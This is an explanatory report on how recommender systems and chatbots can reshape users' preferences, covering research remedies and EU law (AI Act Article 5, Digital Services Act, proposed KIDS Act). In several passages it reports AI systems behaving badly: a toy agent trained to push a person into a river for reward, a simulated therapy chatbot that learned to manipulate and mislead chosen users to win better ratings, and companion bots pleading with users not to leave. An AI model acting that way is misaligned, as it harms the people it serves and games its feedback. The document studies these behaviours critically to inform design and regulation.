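In the earlier invented example, always showing Ruth politics produced 91.70 clicks over 100 evenings, and always showing her baking produced 64.95. If the score is instead calculated with her preferences held at their starting values of 0.60 for baking and 0.40 for politics, baking produces 60 clicks and politics produces 40. Looking further ahead doesn't change the result, because politics scores lower than baking every evening.

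Freezing today's preferences like this is the simplest default. Engineers could also use a rule of thumb for how tastes usually drift, or simulate how they would develop under a policy that everyone trusts. Farquhar and colleagues consider the last option the most principled, but it needs the best simulator.

A path-specific objective stops the system from gaining by changing users' preferences but, unlike Carroll and colleagues' method, doesn't penalise it when preferences change. Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the difference with an agent whose task is to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way round earns 1 point. The short way earns 10, but a person is standing on the path beside a river. Ordinary training teaches the agent to push the person into the river and take the short way. With a path-specific objective, the agent calculates its reward as though the person will stay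 on the path, so pushing gains it nothing and it goes the long way. But if the person happens to fall in, the agent takes the short way.

Farquhar and colleagues also tested an agent that acted at random one time in ten. It sometimes pushed the person in by accident, and then used the clear path. They think designers often want this flexibility. That is often true for recommenders, since a feed should adapt when an election makes Ruth more interested in politics. But the feed would adapt in the same way if it had accidentally increased her interest itself. Many small accidents, with the feed adapting after each one, could change her interests as much as a deliberate plan would have.

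In the simulated news feed, all three ways of setting the default slowed the drift in users' interests but did not stop it, with no meaningful loss of accuracy and less than 15 per cent extra training time. Even random recommendations moved users' interests somewhat. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that their method makes a system safe only if preferences are "stable", meaning that influence the system has no incentive to exert rarely does harm. They suspect that political preferences may be fairly stable, because people already live among many attempts to sway them. They add that this could fail if the content that most interests someone with a given outlook would also radicalise her.

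A company that wanted to use the method would soon need Carroll and colleagues' simulator too. Experiments on real users cannot measure the score beyond a single step without further assumptions, because Ruth cannot watch a year of politics and still have the preferences she would have had without it. The engineers would have to estimate her preferences, model how they change, and decide which parts of her mind count as delicate. Farquhar and colleagues point out that this last decision is a moral one.

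### Asking people instead of watching them

Companies can already do some simpler things. One is to rank items partly by what people say they want.

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compared Twitter's engagement-based ranking with a chronological feed. The algorithm showed people more emotional posts and more posts hostile to the other political side, and users did not prefer the political tweets it picked. The researchers also found that a feed ranked by users' stated preferences would contain less angry, partisan and hostile material, but perhaps more of what people already agreed with.

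Facebook uses a version of this idea. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes how the company asks randomly chosen viewers to rate, from 1 to 5, how well a video they have just watched matches their interests. Few people see the question, so engineers trained a small model to predict everyone else's answers from the main system's existing predictions. When the company's older rules marked a video as matching a viewer's interests, the viewer agreed 48 per cent of the time, compared with 63 per cent for the new model. In a live test, high survey ratings rose by 5.4 per cent and low ones fell by 6.8 per cent.

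These are Meta's own figures, and the predicted answer is only one of several inputs to the ranking. The company also judged the change by whether it improved retention, so it might not have released a version that users liked more but returned to less often.

Surveys help with the viewer who is still awake at one in the morning and wishes she weren't, because her answer can differ from her clicks. They help much less when preferences have changed. By autumn, Ruth would truthfully rate a political video 5 out of 5 for matching her interests. Krueger and colleagues point out that systems trained on human feedback, like those trained on clicks, can improve their scores by making people easier to satisfy.

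The questions themselves may have some influence on the answers. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, review evidence that people form many preferences on the spot, so their answers depend on whether a researcher asks them to choose, rate or price an option. They want designers to govern how AI systems influence the way people's preferences develop, instead of treating those preferences as a fixed target. The paper proposes a framework for this but does not test it.

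### Controls, resets and reminders

Moehring and colleagues would let users choose between several recommenders, at least one of which must aim at long-term value. Users could also say which kinds of item they want to see or block, and platforms would have to obey. Children would get the long-term version by default, or an unpersonalised feed if the platform knew too little about what benefits them. The report opposes making chronological feeds the standard alternative, because they reward whoever posts most often. (European law already requires some controls of this kind.)

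A binding setting can limit the incentive. If Ruth chooses in the spring to see at most one political video a week, and the platform obeys, then making her enthusiastic about politics would gain the platform at most one extra click a week.

Most existing controls are weaker. Meta's *Facebook Video AI system* mentions options for customising what people see, and Tubefilter's *Meta's TikTok-ification continues with a new algorithm for Facebook Reels* (2025) reports that a "Not Interested" button should in theory help Facebook learn each user's habits faster. The button lets a user correct the system's estimate of what they want now, but it doesn't let them tell the system that they would like to want something else.

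Resetting a recommender clears what it has learned about a user but doesn't change her preferences. Suppose a feed has led Ruth to want politics on 95 evenings out of 100, and she then clears her history. If the new feed starts by offering baking and politics equally often, she will click on politics 19 times for every click on baking, and the system will soon return to its earlier recommendations. A reset is more useful to someone whose preferences the system inferred wrongly, or whose life has changed.

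Reminders to stop can go badly wrong. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) studied a 2022 campaign on one of China's largest short-video apps. Twenty-eight celebrities recorded friendly clips, mostly under thirty seconds long, telling viewers that it was late and time to sleep. Between 1 and 5 a.m., the app ranked these clips higher for a randomly chosen tenth of its users until each had received one. The researchers compared 100,000 users from that group with 100,000 others.

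During the campaign week, late-night use rose by 14.75 per cent and total use by 2.18 per cent. Use stayed higher for weeks after the campaign ended. Luo and colleagues think that the app had been showing some people less celebrity content than they would have liked. On this account, the reminders prompted them to respond to celebrities, and the recommender learned from those responses and showed them more celebrity entertainment. The campaign could have had this effect without changing anyone's tastes, by helping the system learn tastes it had missed.

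The stopping point was odd because it was itself another video, featuring a famous person. A better one would probably sit outside the feed, like the end of a page, and the company would keep people's reactions to it out of the training data. Luo and colleagues didn't test this design. The closest evidence comes from Allcott and colleagues' experiment, in which time limits that people set for themselves reduced use.

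### What the alternatives cost

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested five alternative rankings for six months around the American election of 2024. In the trial, 9,386 people installed a browser extension that changed their feeds on Facebook, Reddit and X. One version moved up posts and comments that software rated as compassionate, curious or well reasoned, and a second also moved down insults and outrage. A third replaced political posts with ones that challenged stereotypes about the parties, and a fourth replaced them with ones that a language model predicted both sides would value. The fifth added news from 95 credible sources. A control group kept the platforms' own rankings.

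*The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues, 2025) estimates how much people would watch if Netflix replaced its recommender with an older method of personalisation, called matrix factorisation, or with a simple ranking by popularity. The estimates come from a statistical model of how people responded to differences in what Netflix showed them, not from making either change. The researchers checked the model against a randomised experiment.

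| Design | Compared with | Change in engagement |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty on preference shifts (Carroll and colleagues) | The same long-horizon training without it, simulated users | −30% |
| Older personalisation method (Zielnicki and colleagues) | Netflix's recommender, estimated | −4% |
| Popularity ranking (Zielnicki and colleagues) | Netflix's recommender, estimated | −12% |
| Survey-trained ranking (Meta) | Facebook Reels without it, over 10 million users | +5.2% |
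| Five alternative rankings, pooled (Stray and colleagues) | The platforms' own rankings | Facebook −22 seconds a day; Reddit −12 seconds; X +19 seconds |

Outside the simulation these losses are modest, and in two cases engagement rose. But the designs with real-world figures address different problems from Carroll and colleagues' penalty. A popularity ranking cannot target Ruth individually to change her tastes. It also recommends the same titles to everyone, and Zielnicki and colleagues estimate that viewing would become less diverse under both alternatives. Matrix factorisation still learns from what people watch, so it could contribute to a narrowing loop.

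In the American trial, the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other shrank by about 1.5 points on a 100-point scale across the five rankings, a small change in the direction the researchers wanted. Users also reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, and their well-being did not detectably change. The extra time people spent on X therefore doesn't show that they enjoyed it more. In Stafford's *Another algorithm is possible*, Stray says the team doesn't know why the platforms differed. Stafford guesses that X had made its feed so infuriating that the alternatives came as a relief.

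Stray and colleagues conclude that such rankings need not conflict with a business that depends on engagement. That conclusion is fair for the average participant, but the extension worked only on desktop computers, and the sample left out people who removed it within a week. The rankings also replace one influence with another. They reorder or swap posts in a feed that the platform has already selected for engagement, and four of the five aim to change how people feel about their opponents. Many people would approve of that aim, but it differs from designing a feed with no incentive to change its users.

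### Checking against a group left out

Even with these designs, it is still necessary to find out how a recommender has affected people after its release. Moehring and colleagues want platforms to always keep a holdout group of users who are exempt from design changes for at least twelve months. Platforms would publish the combined results, and an independent auditor would check them. The length of the holdout matters because a shorter test can miss later effects. The sleep reminders, for example, still had effects weeks after the campaign ended.

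A holdout group still gets recommendations from last year's system, so comparing it with everyone else shows the effect of a year of updates but not the effects that both versions share. Adding a group with an unpersonalised feed would help to measure those.

The choice of measure matters at least as much. If the company compares only viewing time and return visits, an update that made people easier to satisfy will look like a success. The auditor could instead give both groups Freitas-Groff's proposed menu test, which compares what people choose away from the app and how predictable their choices are. The test needs so few people that the expense would be negligible for a platform with millions of users.

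Long tests also carry a risk. If a company tries several versions of its recommender for a year and keeps whichever one retains the most users, the testing itself optimises for retention over a year. It would favour versions that change users' preferences in ways that raise retention only after months, which short tests would miss. Moehring and colleagues also want platforms to publish the measures they use to judge their product teams. Outsiders could then see whether a company was using its holdout group to catch such changes or to select for them.

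## The European ban on manipulative AI

Companies can mostly choose whether to adopt designs like these, but some manipulation by AI has been illegal in the European Union since 2 February 2025. The first bans in the AI Act, the Union's general law on artificial intelligence, began to apply on that date. Two of them, in points (a) and (b) of Article 5(1), concern manipulation, and neither mentions preferences.

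### What Article 5 prohibits

| | Point (a) | Point (b) |
|---|---|---|
| What the system does | Uses subliminal, "purposefully manipulative" or deceptive techniques | Exploits a vulnerability due to age, disability or "a specific social or economic situation" |
| Objective or effect | Materially distorting the behaviour of a person or group | The same |
| The decision | People become appreciably less able to make an informed decision, and take one they would not otherwise have taken | No such condition |
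| Harm | Significant harm to that person, another person or a group, or a reasonable likelihood of it | Significant harm to that person or another person, or a reasonable likelihood of it |

A system is illegal only if it meets every condition in one of the columns. The bans apply to companies that supply a system and to organisations that use it.

The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) are the main guide to these conditions. They are not binding, because only the Court of Justice of the European Union can settle what the Act means, but national authorities will probably start from them. Fines for breaking the bans can reach €35 million or 7 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Authorities have been able to enforce the bans since 2 August 2025, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red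 Lines under the EU AI Act*.

### Manipulation that nobody planned

The European Commission considers a technique "purposefully" manipulative if it objectively aims to influence people in a way that undermines their free choice, even if no human intended this. A system may learn to manipulate from examples in its training data, or because manipulation earns better ratings from the people whose feedback trains it. Williams and colleagues' simulated chatbot learned to manipulate in the second way.

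The Commission exempts manipulation that is "merely incidental", as long as the company took suitable precautions wherever significant harm was reasonably likely. This exemption might cover a short-sighted recommender that narrows Ruth's interests as a by-product of maximising clicks, but probably not a long-horizon policy that gives up clicks to change her interests.

The manipulation can also be something people notice but "are not able to control or resist", according to *Recital 29*, part of the Act's preamble. The Act can therefore protect Mina even though she understands how her video app keeps her watching. However, the bans cover only what an AI system does. A timer that starts the next video is ordinary software, so Mina's complaint would probably have to concern the model that picks the videos.

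### When influence goes too far

A system materially distorts behaviour if its effect is substantial. The European Commission follows consumer law, where authorities need only show that a practice is likely to change an average consumer's decision, without proving that it changed anybody's. For AI, they would normally consider the average member of the group that the system affects. Authorities could then overlook harm from a system that harms only a few people, as Williams and colleagues' chatbot learned to do. The Commission therefore lets them consider particular individuals when a system closely tailors its manipulation.

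According to the Commission, a person has to know the available options, their risks and benefits, and how the AI system might affect her behaviour to make an informed decision. A platform could explain its ranking and offer many settings without telling users how months of recommendations tend to affect them.

The ban does not cover lawful persuasion, which the Commission describes as open about its aims, accurate and respectful of people's freedom to decide. One of its examples is a recommender that bases personalised suggestions on "transparent algorithms and user preferences and controls". Its example of manipulation is an advertising system that secretly infers people's emotions and offers them products at higher prices when they are most likely to buy.

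The recommender example assumes that the user's preferences are her own. If a feed has changed what Ruth wants, we can't conclude that it respected her freedom just because it now follows her preferences.

Many cases will probably depend on harm, which can be physical, psychological, financial or economic. The Commission tells authorities to consider how severe the harm is, how many people it affects, how long it lasts, whether it is reversible and whether the victims are vulnerable. *Recital 29* also covers harms that accumulate over time. But the Commission says the effect on individuals must always be significant, so the ban would seem not to cover a feed that slightly harmed each of ten million people.

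The Commission's list of harms does not include lost time. Allcott and colleagues attributed 48 minutes a day to self-control problems, which comes to 292 hours a year. It's unclear whether an authority could count those hours as harm unless people also lost sleep, health or money.

These two points allow even secret manipulation where significant harm is unlikely. The Commission gives the example of a therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking. It also permits a music platform that infers listeners' moods and recommends songs to match, while avoiding too many depressing ones. Daniel's music service would therefore be unlikely to break the ban, even if it manipulated him.

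### Companions and dependence

The European Commission comes closest to describing a change in what people want when it discusses AI companions. It imagines an app whose human-like features and emotional cues influence users' "feelings, dispositions, and opinions" and make them emotionally dependent on it. The Commission has grave harms in mind, such as suicidal behaviour. A companion that is more engaging because it is human-like stays legal unless it is otherwise manipulative in a way likely to cause serious harm or unhealthy dependency.

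It is unclear whether the ban covers the farewell messages that De Freitas and colleagues studied. Pleading with a user not to leave could well be a manipulative technique, but keeping them for another minute is not significant harm. A regulator would have to show how hundreds of such evenings affect people. The company could point to Kirk and colleagues' trial, in which a month with a warm chatbot increased attachment but did not damage mental health on average.

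The ban applies more clearly to dangerous advice. The Commission describes a well-being chatbot that encourages people to exercise without rest or water. If some users are likely to follow the advice and suffer a heart attack or similarly serious harm, and the company has not taken suitable precautions, the chatbot is illegal even if nobody intended the harm. Much the same reasoning would apply to a company that released a chatbot like Williams and colleagues' therapy chatbot.

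Point (b) gives children more protection. Authorities don't have to show that the system impaired an informed decision, and a risk that is acceptable for adults may be unacceptable for children. The Commission's examples include a game that analyses each child's behaviour and gives out personalised, unpredictable rewards to encourage compulsive play, and a human-like system that fosters unhealthy attachment. The Commission adds that keeping children dependent on a service can help shape their values and beliefs.

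Point (b) lists few vulnerabilities that apply to adults. Loneliness isn't one of them, because anyone can be lonely, though exploiting it might still fall under point (a). The same presumably applies to being tired at eleven at night. The Commission's example closest to Russell's fear about extremism is a chatbot that detects discontent among migrants and pushes them towards extremist views, including violence. This falls under point (b) because migrants are often in an insecure social and economic position.

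### Six months of politics

Suppose that a long-horizon recommender takes six months to steer Ruth from baking to politics, where the advertisements pay more. By autumn she picks politics almost every time and is content. Point (a) would apply to her feed as follows:

| Condition | Ruth's feed | What could settle the doubt |
|---|---|---|
| An AI system in use in the EU | Met | – |
| Manipulative technique | Doubtful | What the training rewarded, and whether the system gained from changing her |
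| Material distortion of behaviour | Probably met, if the feed caused the change | A comparison with similar people who had a different feed |
| Impaired decision | Doubtful | What the platform told her, and whether its controls worked |
| Significant harm | Not met | Evidence of lost health, sleep or money |

It is unclear whether the technique counts as manipulation, because nobody lied to Ruth and she could have skipped any of the videos. The argument that it does is that the system benefited from a gradual change that she didn't know it was causing. The European Commission counts a technique as subliminal if it can influence people who are unaware of its effects on their "value- and opinion-formation". That fits Ruth's case fairly well, although most of the Commission's examples are much cruder, such as images flashed too quickly to notice.

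To prove distortion, an authority would have to show that she made a decision she "would not have otherwise taken". The Act does not specify what her decision should be compared with, so the baseline problem arises again. An election during those six months would make distortion harder to show, because the Commission excludes changes due to outside factors that a company could neither control nor reasonably foresee.

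The case fails because watching politics instead of baking does not harm Ruth. It would be much stronger if the profitable topic were share tips and she lost her savings by following them. It would also be stronger if she stayed up every night and developed insomnia and anxiety, both of which the Commission mentions when it discusses addictive design. If Ruth were fourteen, an authority could turn to point (b), but it would still have to show likely harm.

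Suppose that she did suffer serious harm. The authority would then need a plausible causal link from the technique to the change in her behaviour, and from that change to the harm. It could look for four kinds of evidence:

1. **Training records.** These would show what the system earned reward for and how far ahead it looked. Kasirzadeh and Evans's comparison could then test whether it exploited its influence on her preferences, though this would probably require a simulator, which could be wrong.
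2. **A randomised comparison.** Some users would get a plainer feed for the same six months. Both groups would then take Freitas-Groff's menu test away from the app. Since both groups would live through the same election, this would separate its effect from the feed's.
3. **Outcomes.** The authority would compare sleep, spending or health between the two groups.
4. **Internal documents.** These would show what the company knew and did. The Commission asks whether it could reasonably have foreseen the harm and whether it took suitable precautions.

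The authority could act before any harm happens, because likely harm is enough. But simulations alone would probably not persuade a court. The Commission wants an assessment based on current science and any available information about the system's real-world effects.

The company holds most of this evidence, and the rule about foreseeability gives it a reason not to collect more. A long experiment showing that its feed harms people would be evidence against it. A company that avoids such research could still be liable, because the test is what it could have foreseen, but the case would be harder to prove.

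The Commission's AI Office would enforce the ban on the largest platforms. According to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*, a 2026 amendment put the Office in charge of AI systems built into very large platforms and search engines, with some exceptions. Digital Policy Alert dates this power from 2 August 2026. The Office can ask informally for information about such systems or demand it by formal decision, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. If it issues a decision, it can fine a company for an incomplete answer as well as a false one.

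Insiders may be just as useful. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) describes an anonymous channel for engineers, contractors and others who work with the companies the Office supervises. Ruth could use the ordinary complaints tool, but she would have to identify herself and describe what happened. She probably wouldn't know there was anything to report.

### "Behaviour" or "preferences"

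The Commission's first draft of the Act covered subliminal techniques and the exploitation of vulnerable groups. Critics objected that "subliminal" was too narrow to cover most manipulation by AI. In 2022, Franklin and co-authors argued that the draft also left out changes in people's preferences.

In June 2023, the European Parliament voted to extend the ban to purposefully manipulative and deceptive techniques, and to cover an AI system's effects as well as its objectives. The final text kept both changes. The Future of Privacy Forum attributes the wider range of techniques to Parliament's amendments and notes that the ban applies even without intent to manipulate.

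Two months after that vote, in *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, Franklin, Tomei and Gorman urged lawmakers to expand the term "behaviour" to include "preferences", because the two influence each other. They also wanted the Act to protect people's full "psychometric profiles", which cover more than personality traits.

Lawmakers adopted neither proposal. Points (a) and (b) refer only to behaviour, and the vulnerabilities in point (b) do not include personality, although the Act's bans on social scoring and on predicting crime do mention it. The European Commission's later guidelines partly fill this gap by stating that a system can impair people's decisions through "opinion- and belief-formation". This could help an authority argue that months of influence on Ruth's thinking impaired her choices. But the guidelines can only interpret the text, and they still require a distortion of behaviour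 that leads to significant harm.

Adding "preferences" to the Act would make less difference than the dispute suggests, because a changed preference usually affects behaviour eventually. It would mainly remove the platform's defence that Ruth's behaviour isn't distorted because she is doing exactly what she wants. An authority could reply that the system had distorted what she wants, and could act before she had made any harmful choices. The authority would still have to show significant harm, so the addition wouldn't by itself make her feed illegal.

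### Whether the ban is too narrow

*Cognitive freedom and legal accountability* argues that targeted advertising and algorithmic curation weaken independent judgement. It calls for precise definitions, mandatory transparency, real-time audits and continuous oversight of AI systems by independent bodies.

The criticism that the ban is too narrow is most convincing when harm is spread thinly across many people or doesn't fit the usual categories. A platform could profit by changing what millions of people want without breaking either rule, as long as it didn't seriously damage anyone's health or finances. Lawmakers could have set a lower threshold, since European consumer law on misleading and aggressive practices doesn't require significant harm.

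The European Commission argues that the ban should be read narrowly because violations of it are the most serious in the Act and carry the highest fines. Preference changes give further reasons for a narrow reading. Researchers do not agree on which changes are bad, and if the threshold were much lower, officials might have to decide how interested in politics a citizen would have been without her feed, perhaps just before an election. The evidence is also thin, since none of the experiments described earlier isolated a preference shift.

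These are good reasons to keep a high threshold for a ban backed by fines of 7 per cent of turnover, but weaker reasons to leave smaller changes unregulated. Requiring platforms to measure how their feeds change users would be much less drastic than a ban and would produce evidence that authorities lack. The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, already requires the largest platforms to assess some risks from their recommender systems.

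In 2026, lawmakers added bans to Article 5 on AI systems that generate intimate images of people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. According to William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026), a supplier breaks the new rules if producing such material is the system's intended purpose, or if the system lacks adequate safeguards and such output is foreseeable and reproducible without significant technical changes. Unlike the ban on manipulative AI, these bans do not require an authority to show that the system impaired anyone's decision.

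Lawmakers could not copy this approach unchanged for feeds. An authority can recognise a forbidden image by looking at it, but it cannot tell from any of Ruth's videos that her preferences have changed. The test of foreseeable results and adequate safeguards could still be useful. If a company's own experiments repeatedly showed that its feed drew people into compulsive use, the law could require the company to prevent this, and an authority would not have to prove significant harm to particular users.

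### Enforcement up to December 2026

The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026, introduced the new bans, which have applied since 2 December. William Fry describes them as additions to Article 5 and mentions no change to the points on manipulation.

No case under point (a) or (b) had become public by early December 2026. National authorities may have opened investigations without announcing them, so the lack of public cases doesn't show that companies are complying. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August, but Mondaq reports that they concerned the safety of general-purpose AI models, their training data and copyright.

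When the bans on sexual images took effect, the Commission immediately sent Apple, Google and Meta questions under the Digital Services Act about apps that create such images, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). That law may also be more convenient than the manipulation ban for questions about feeds, since it doesn't require the Commission to prove manipulation first.

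If authorities do act under the AI Act, corrective orders may be a bigger threat to companies than fines. Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam told Help Net Security that he expects more corrective orders than large fines in the first year. He thinks an order to stop using a system until the company can prove compliance could hurt more than a single fine. For a video platform, such an order might mean running a simpler recommender in the meantime and losing some engagement.

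## European rules on addictive and deceptive design

Under the AI Act, an authority has to show that manipulation caused significant harm or was reasonably likely to. But under the Digital Services Act, the European Commission can act against a very large platform for failing to examine the risks of its own design, even if nobody can prove that the design harmed a particular user. The Digital Services Act has applied in full since February 2024, and the Commission has used it against TikTok and Meta. If adopted, two proposals from the autumn of 2026, the KIDS Act for minors and the Digital Fairness Act for consumers in general, would add more specific rules.

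### What platforms must already do

Article 25 of the Digital Services Act deals with dark patterns. It prohibits platforms from designing interfaces that deceive or manipulate users, or otherwise materially impair their ability to decide freely. The Act's examples include repeatedly asking for a choice the user has already made, and making a service harder to leave than to join. If Ruth turns off notifications and her video app asks her every evening to turn them back on, she may have a complaint under Article 25.

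Article 25 covers less than its wording suggests. It applies only to online platforms and excludes practices that EU consumer law or data protection law already covers (EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, *The Digital Fairness Act*, 2026). For example, consumer law covers a false countdown in a shop. Article 25 also concerns the interface, so it may not stop a feed with no deceptive buttons from steering Ruth towards politics.

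Article 27 of the Digital Services Act requires platforms to explain in plain language which criteria matter most in choosing what their recommenders show people. Under Article 38, very large platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, must also offer a version of each recommender that does not use profiling. Profiling is the automated use of personal data to predict things such as someone's interests.

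A feed without profiling can't pick political videos for Ruth based on how they would change her preferences. It could still show everyone the most popular videos, and what is popular depends partly on what profiled feeds have led other people to like. Ruth also has to find the setting that turns profiling off and choose it. The explanation required by Article 27 would probably tell her little about how the system was trained. A company could truthfully list watch time, likes and survey answers as its main criteria without revealing whether the training rewards the next click or clicks over the next six months.

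Article 28 gives minors more protection. It requires platforms they can use to give them a high level of privacy, safety and security, and bans advertising based on profiling if the platform knows with reasonable certainty that the user is a minor. Since "a high level of safety" is vague, the Commission published guidelines in July 2025, which run to more than 60 pages according to Galissaire's *Where Does the KIDS Act Fit in the EU’s Digital Rulebook?* (2026). Mondaq's *European Commission Issues DSA Guidance On Protecting Children Online* reports that the guidelines recommend keeping autoplay, push notifications and "streaks" (rewards for keeping up daily contact) off by default.

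InfoCom's *ΕΕ* (2025) reports that the guidelines also call on platforms to prioritize what young users say they want over tracking what they do, and to stop recommending a kind of content once a young user has refused it. If a girl refuses diet videos and the platform can never show them to her again, it gains nothing by making her want them more. However, her stated wishes are a poor guide once the feed has changed them.

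Platforms don't have to follow the guidelines, but the Commission calls them a "significant and meaningful benchmark" for judging compliance, according to Mondaq's *Deep Dive On New Child Online Safety Guidelines*.

Articles 34 and 35 apply only to very large platforms and search engines. At least once a year, these companies must assess the serious risks their services create, including risks to public debate, minors and people's physical and mental well-being. They must consider how their recommenders contribute to those risks and take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures in response. An independent auditor checks their compliance every year.

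These two articles could do more than any other rule in force to change what a recommender is trained to maximise. They list testing and adapting the recommender among the possible measures, though they don't prescribe an objective. If training rewards a recommender for keeping people up at night, the Commission could argue that a bedtime reminder isn't an effective measure while that reward stays in place.

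### The findings against TikTok and Meta

The first case about addictive design that the Commission closed took less than four months. In April 2024, TikTok launched an app called TikTok Lite in France and Spain. It gave users points for watching videos and inviting friends. The Commission opened proceedings, and TikTok suspended the rewards. TikTok then promised to withdraw them from the EU, which it could do without changing its main product, and in August the Commission made that promise legally binding.

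In February 2026, two years after opening an investigation, the Commission issued preliminary findings against four features of TikTok's main app: infinite scroll, autoplay, persistent push notifications and a "highly personalized" recommender. Isola reports that the Commission considered them capable of harming the physical and mental well-being of users, including minors and vulnerable adults.

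According to the Commission's announcement, TikTok had failed to assess these risks properly and had disregarded signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors spent on the app at night and how often people opened it. The Commission also found the existing safeguards inadequate because users could easily dismiss the screen-time tools and parental controls required time and skill from parents. The Commission suggested that TikTok would have to change the basic design of the service, for instance by disabling infinite scroll over time, introducing effective breaks, including at night, and adapting its recommender. TikTok called the findings categorically false and said it would challenge them.

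Opening an app forty times a day is a sign of heavy use, but it doesn't show whether the person wants to use it that much. Allcott and colleagues could separate wanted from unwanted use only by offering people limits and seeing who kept them. The signs the Commission listed also don't show how much of the use comes from autoplay and how much from the recommender. Clinicians dispute whether heavy use is an addiction at all. These gaps would matter a great deal if the Commission had to prove that TikTok addicted its users, but they matter less because the charge is that TikTok did not investigate adequately, though it had the data to do so.

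The AI Act gives companies a reason to avoid research that might count against them, whereas companies covered by Article 34 of the Digital Services Act break the law if they don't assess the risks of their services.

In July 2026, the Commission reached a similar preliminary finding against Meta over infinite scrolling, autoplay, notifications and personalised recommendations on Facebook and Instagram, according to Fakti.bg's *EU proposes measures to tackle dependence on social media*. An earlier finding against Meta, from April, concerned only children under 13 getting onto the two services.

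A preliminary finding is more like an accusation than a verdict. The company can examine the Commission's file, reply in writing and offer changes. If the Commission confirms its view, it can fine the company up to 6 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover. For Meta, the maximum would be about $12 billion, based on the 2025 revenue given in Dagens PS's *EU vill minska mobilberoendet*. Galissaire still described the TikTok finding as preliminary in September, and Fakti.bg described the Meta finding the same way in November.

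The Commission is also extending the argument to shopping. In February 2026 it opened proceedings against the online retailer Shein, partly over points and similar rewards for activity, as Isola reports. Rewarding people for returning each day can build a habit even without a video feed.

### The KIDS Act and children's feeds

The European Commission published its proposal for the KIDS Act ("Keeping Internet Digital Spaces Accountable and Trustworthy") on 17 September 2026. The Commission's *Proposal for EU KIDS Act* presents it mainly as a way to stop children under 15 from opening accounts by themselves on social networks and video sites that put them at risk. A public consultation ran until 3 December, according to Legal 500's *EU Kids Act* (2026), and the European Parliament and the member states still have to agree on a text.

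The features that trigger the age limit include recommenders based on profiling and designs that encourage heavy use. In *Der geplante EU KIDS Act*, Dreyer, a researcher at the Leibniz Institute for Media Research in Hamburg, observes that every large platform now has at least one of these features, so the limit would apply almost everywhere. In principle, a company could avoid the limit by building a service with none of these features. Companies would therefore have a commercial reason to offer children a feed without profiling, whereas the Digital Services Act mostly leaves it to users to choose one.

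Thirteen- and 14-year-olds could spend at most an hour a day on a restricted account set up by a parent. Younger children could use only video services designed for them, through a parent's account. Dreyer reports that recommendations and search would be off for these younger children. A recommender then could not shift their tastes, though whoever picks the videos still could.

The design rules would protect everyone under 18. Article 9 would forbid social networks and video platforms from designing or running their services in ways "intended or likely" to encourage compulsive or excessive use by minors. According to Galissaire, the features it names include autoplay and endless feeds without meaningful breaks, notifications that draw minors back, rewards for posting, and benefits that users lose if they don't return regularly. Because the ban would also cover designs that are only "likely"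 to encourage such use, a company couldn't defend autoplay by saying that it didn't intend that effect.

Legal 500 reports that the proposal would also limit recommendations based on behaviour. A recommender with less of a child's history would have less to exploit. But Mondaq's *EU KIDS Act* notes that many of the proposal's safeguards are default settings, which users could override. A 16-year-old could presumably turn some of them off.

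The 2025 guidelines already recommend letting children reset their feeds, but this too would affect only the child's profile and would not undo a change in what the child likes.

### Chatbots that act like friends

Article 14 of the KIDS Act would apply to AI companions and to general chatbots that minors can use. According to Mondaq's *The EU's KIDS Act*, the proposal defines a companion as a system designed for sustained, personalised interaction that simulates or facilitates a social, emotional or interpersonal relationship. Companies would have to avoid features and behaviour that simulate relationships between people and are "likely to create emotional dependencies".

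Zarkos (2026) explains in *Article 14 of the Proposed EU KIDS Act* that the rule would still let chatbots sound human, express emotion and seem close to the user, as long as they didn't simulate a relationship in a way likely to cause dependency. To enforce it, an authority would not have to establish everything the AI Act requires for a ban, such as distorted behaviour and significant harm.

Article 14 could affect the farewell messages that De Freitas and colleagues studied. A companion chatbot that pleads with a 15-year-old not to abandon it simulates a relationship in much the way Article 14 describes, even if each plea keeps her for only a minute. Hinting at something more to say, the tactic that kept adults longest, is a less obvious case because it works partly through curiosity. It might instead fall under the proposal's rules on excessive use, which Article 14 also applies to chatbots.

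*Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?* (Roeingh, 2026) gives the example of a companion that remembers a child was lonely yesterday, says it missed her and promises always to be there. Each message looks harmless alone, but over weeks she may come to rely more on the companion and less on other people. Article 14 can cover this kind of attachment, which a rule about individual messages would miss.

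By default, chatbots could not use what a minor had told them in earlier conversations, except where safety requires it. For example, a chatbot might need to remember that a child had mentioned suicide the night before. The evidence for restricting memory is mixed. Memory had little effect in Kirk and colleagues' trial with adults, but it helped the simulated chatbot in Williams and colleagues' study choose which users to mislead. Even with the restriction, a chatbot could detect signs of vulnerability within a single conversation.

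Roeingh also identifies a gap in Article 14, which does not expressly address how companies train their models. A company could keep rewarding its chatbot for replies that users love, as long as the chatbot didn't become likely to create dependency. This leaves engineers free to choose their methods, but it makes the rule rely entirely on the tests for dependency.

### Who has to prove that a design is safe

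The KIDS Act would require companies to produce much of the evidence themselves. Before releasing a chatbot that minors can use, a provider would have to use state-of-the-art methods to test it for risks to minors' health, rights, and mental and emotional development. After release, it would have to monitor harm, though Zarkos notes that micro and small firms would be exempt from this. The largest platforms would have to prove through independent audits that they followed the design rules, according to National Law Review's *The EU KIDS Act*.

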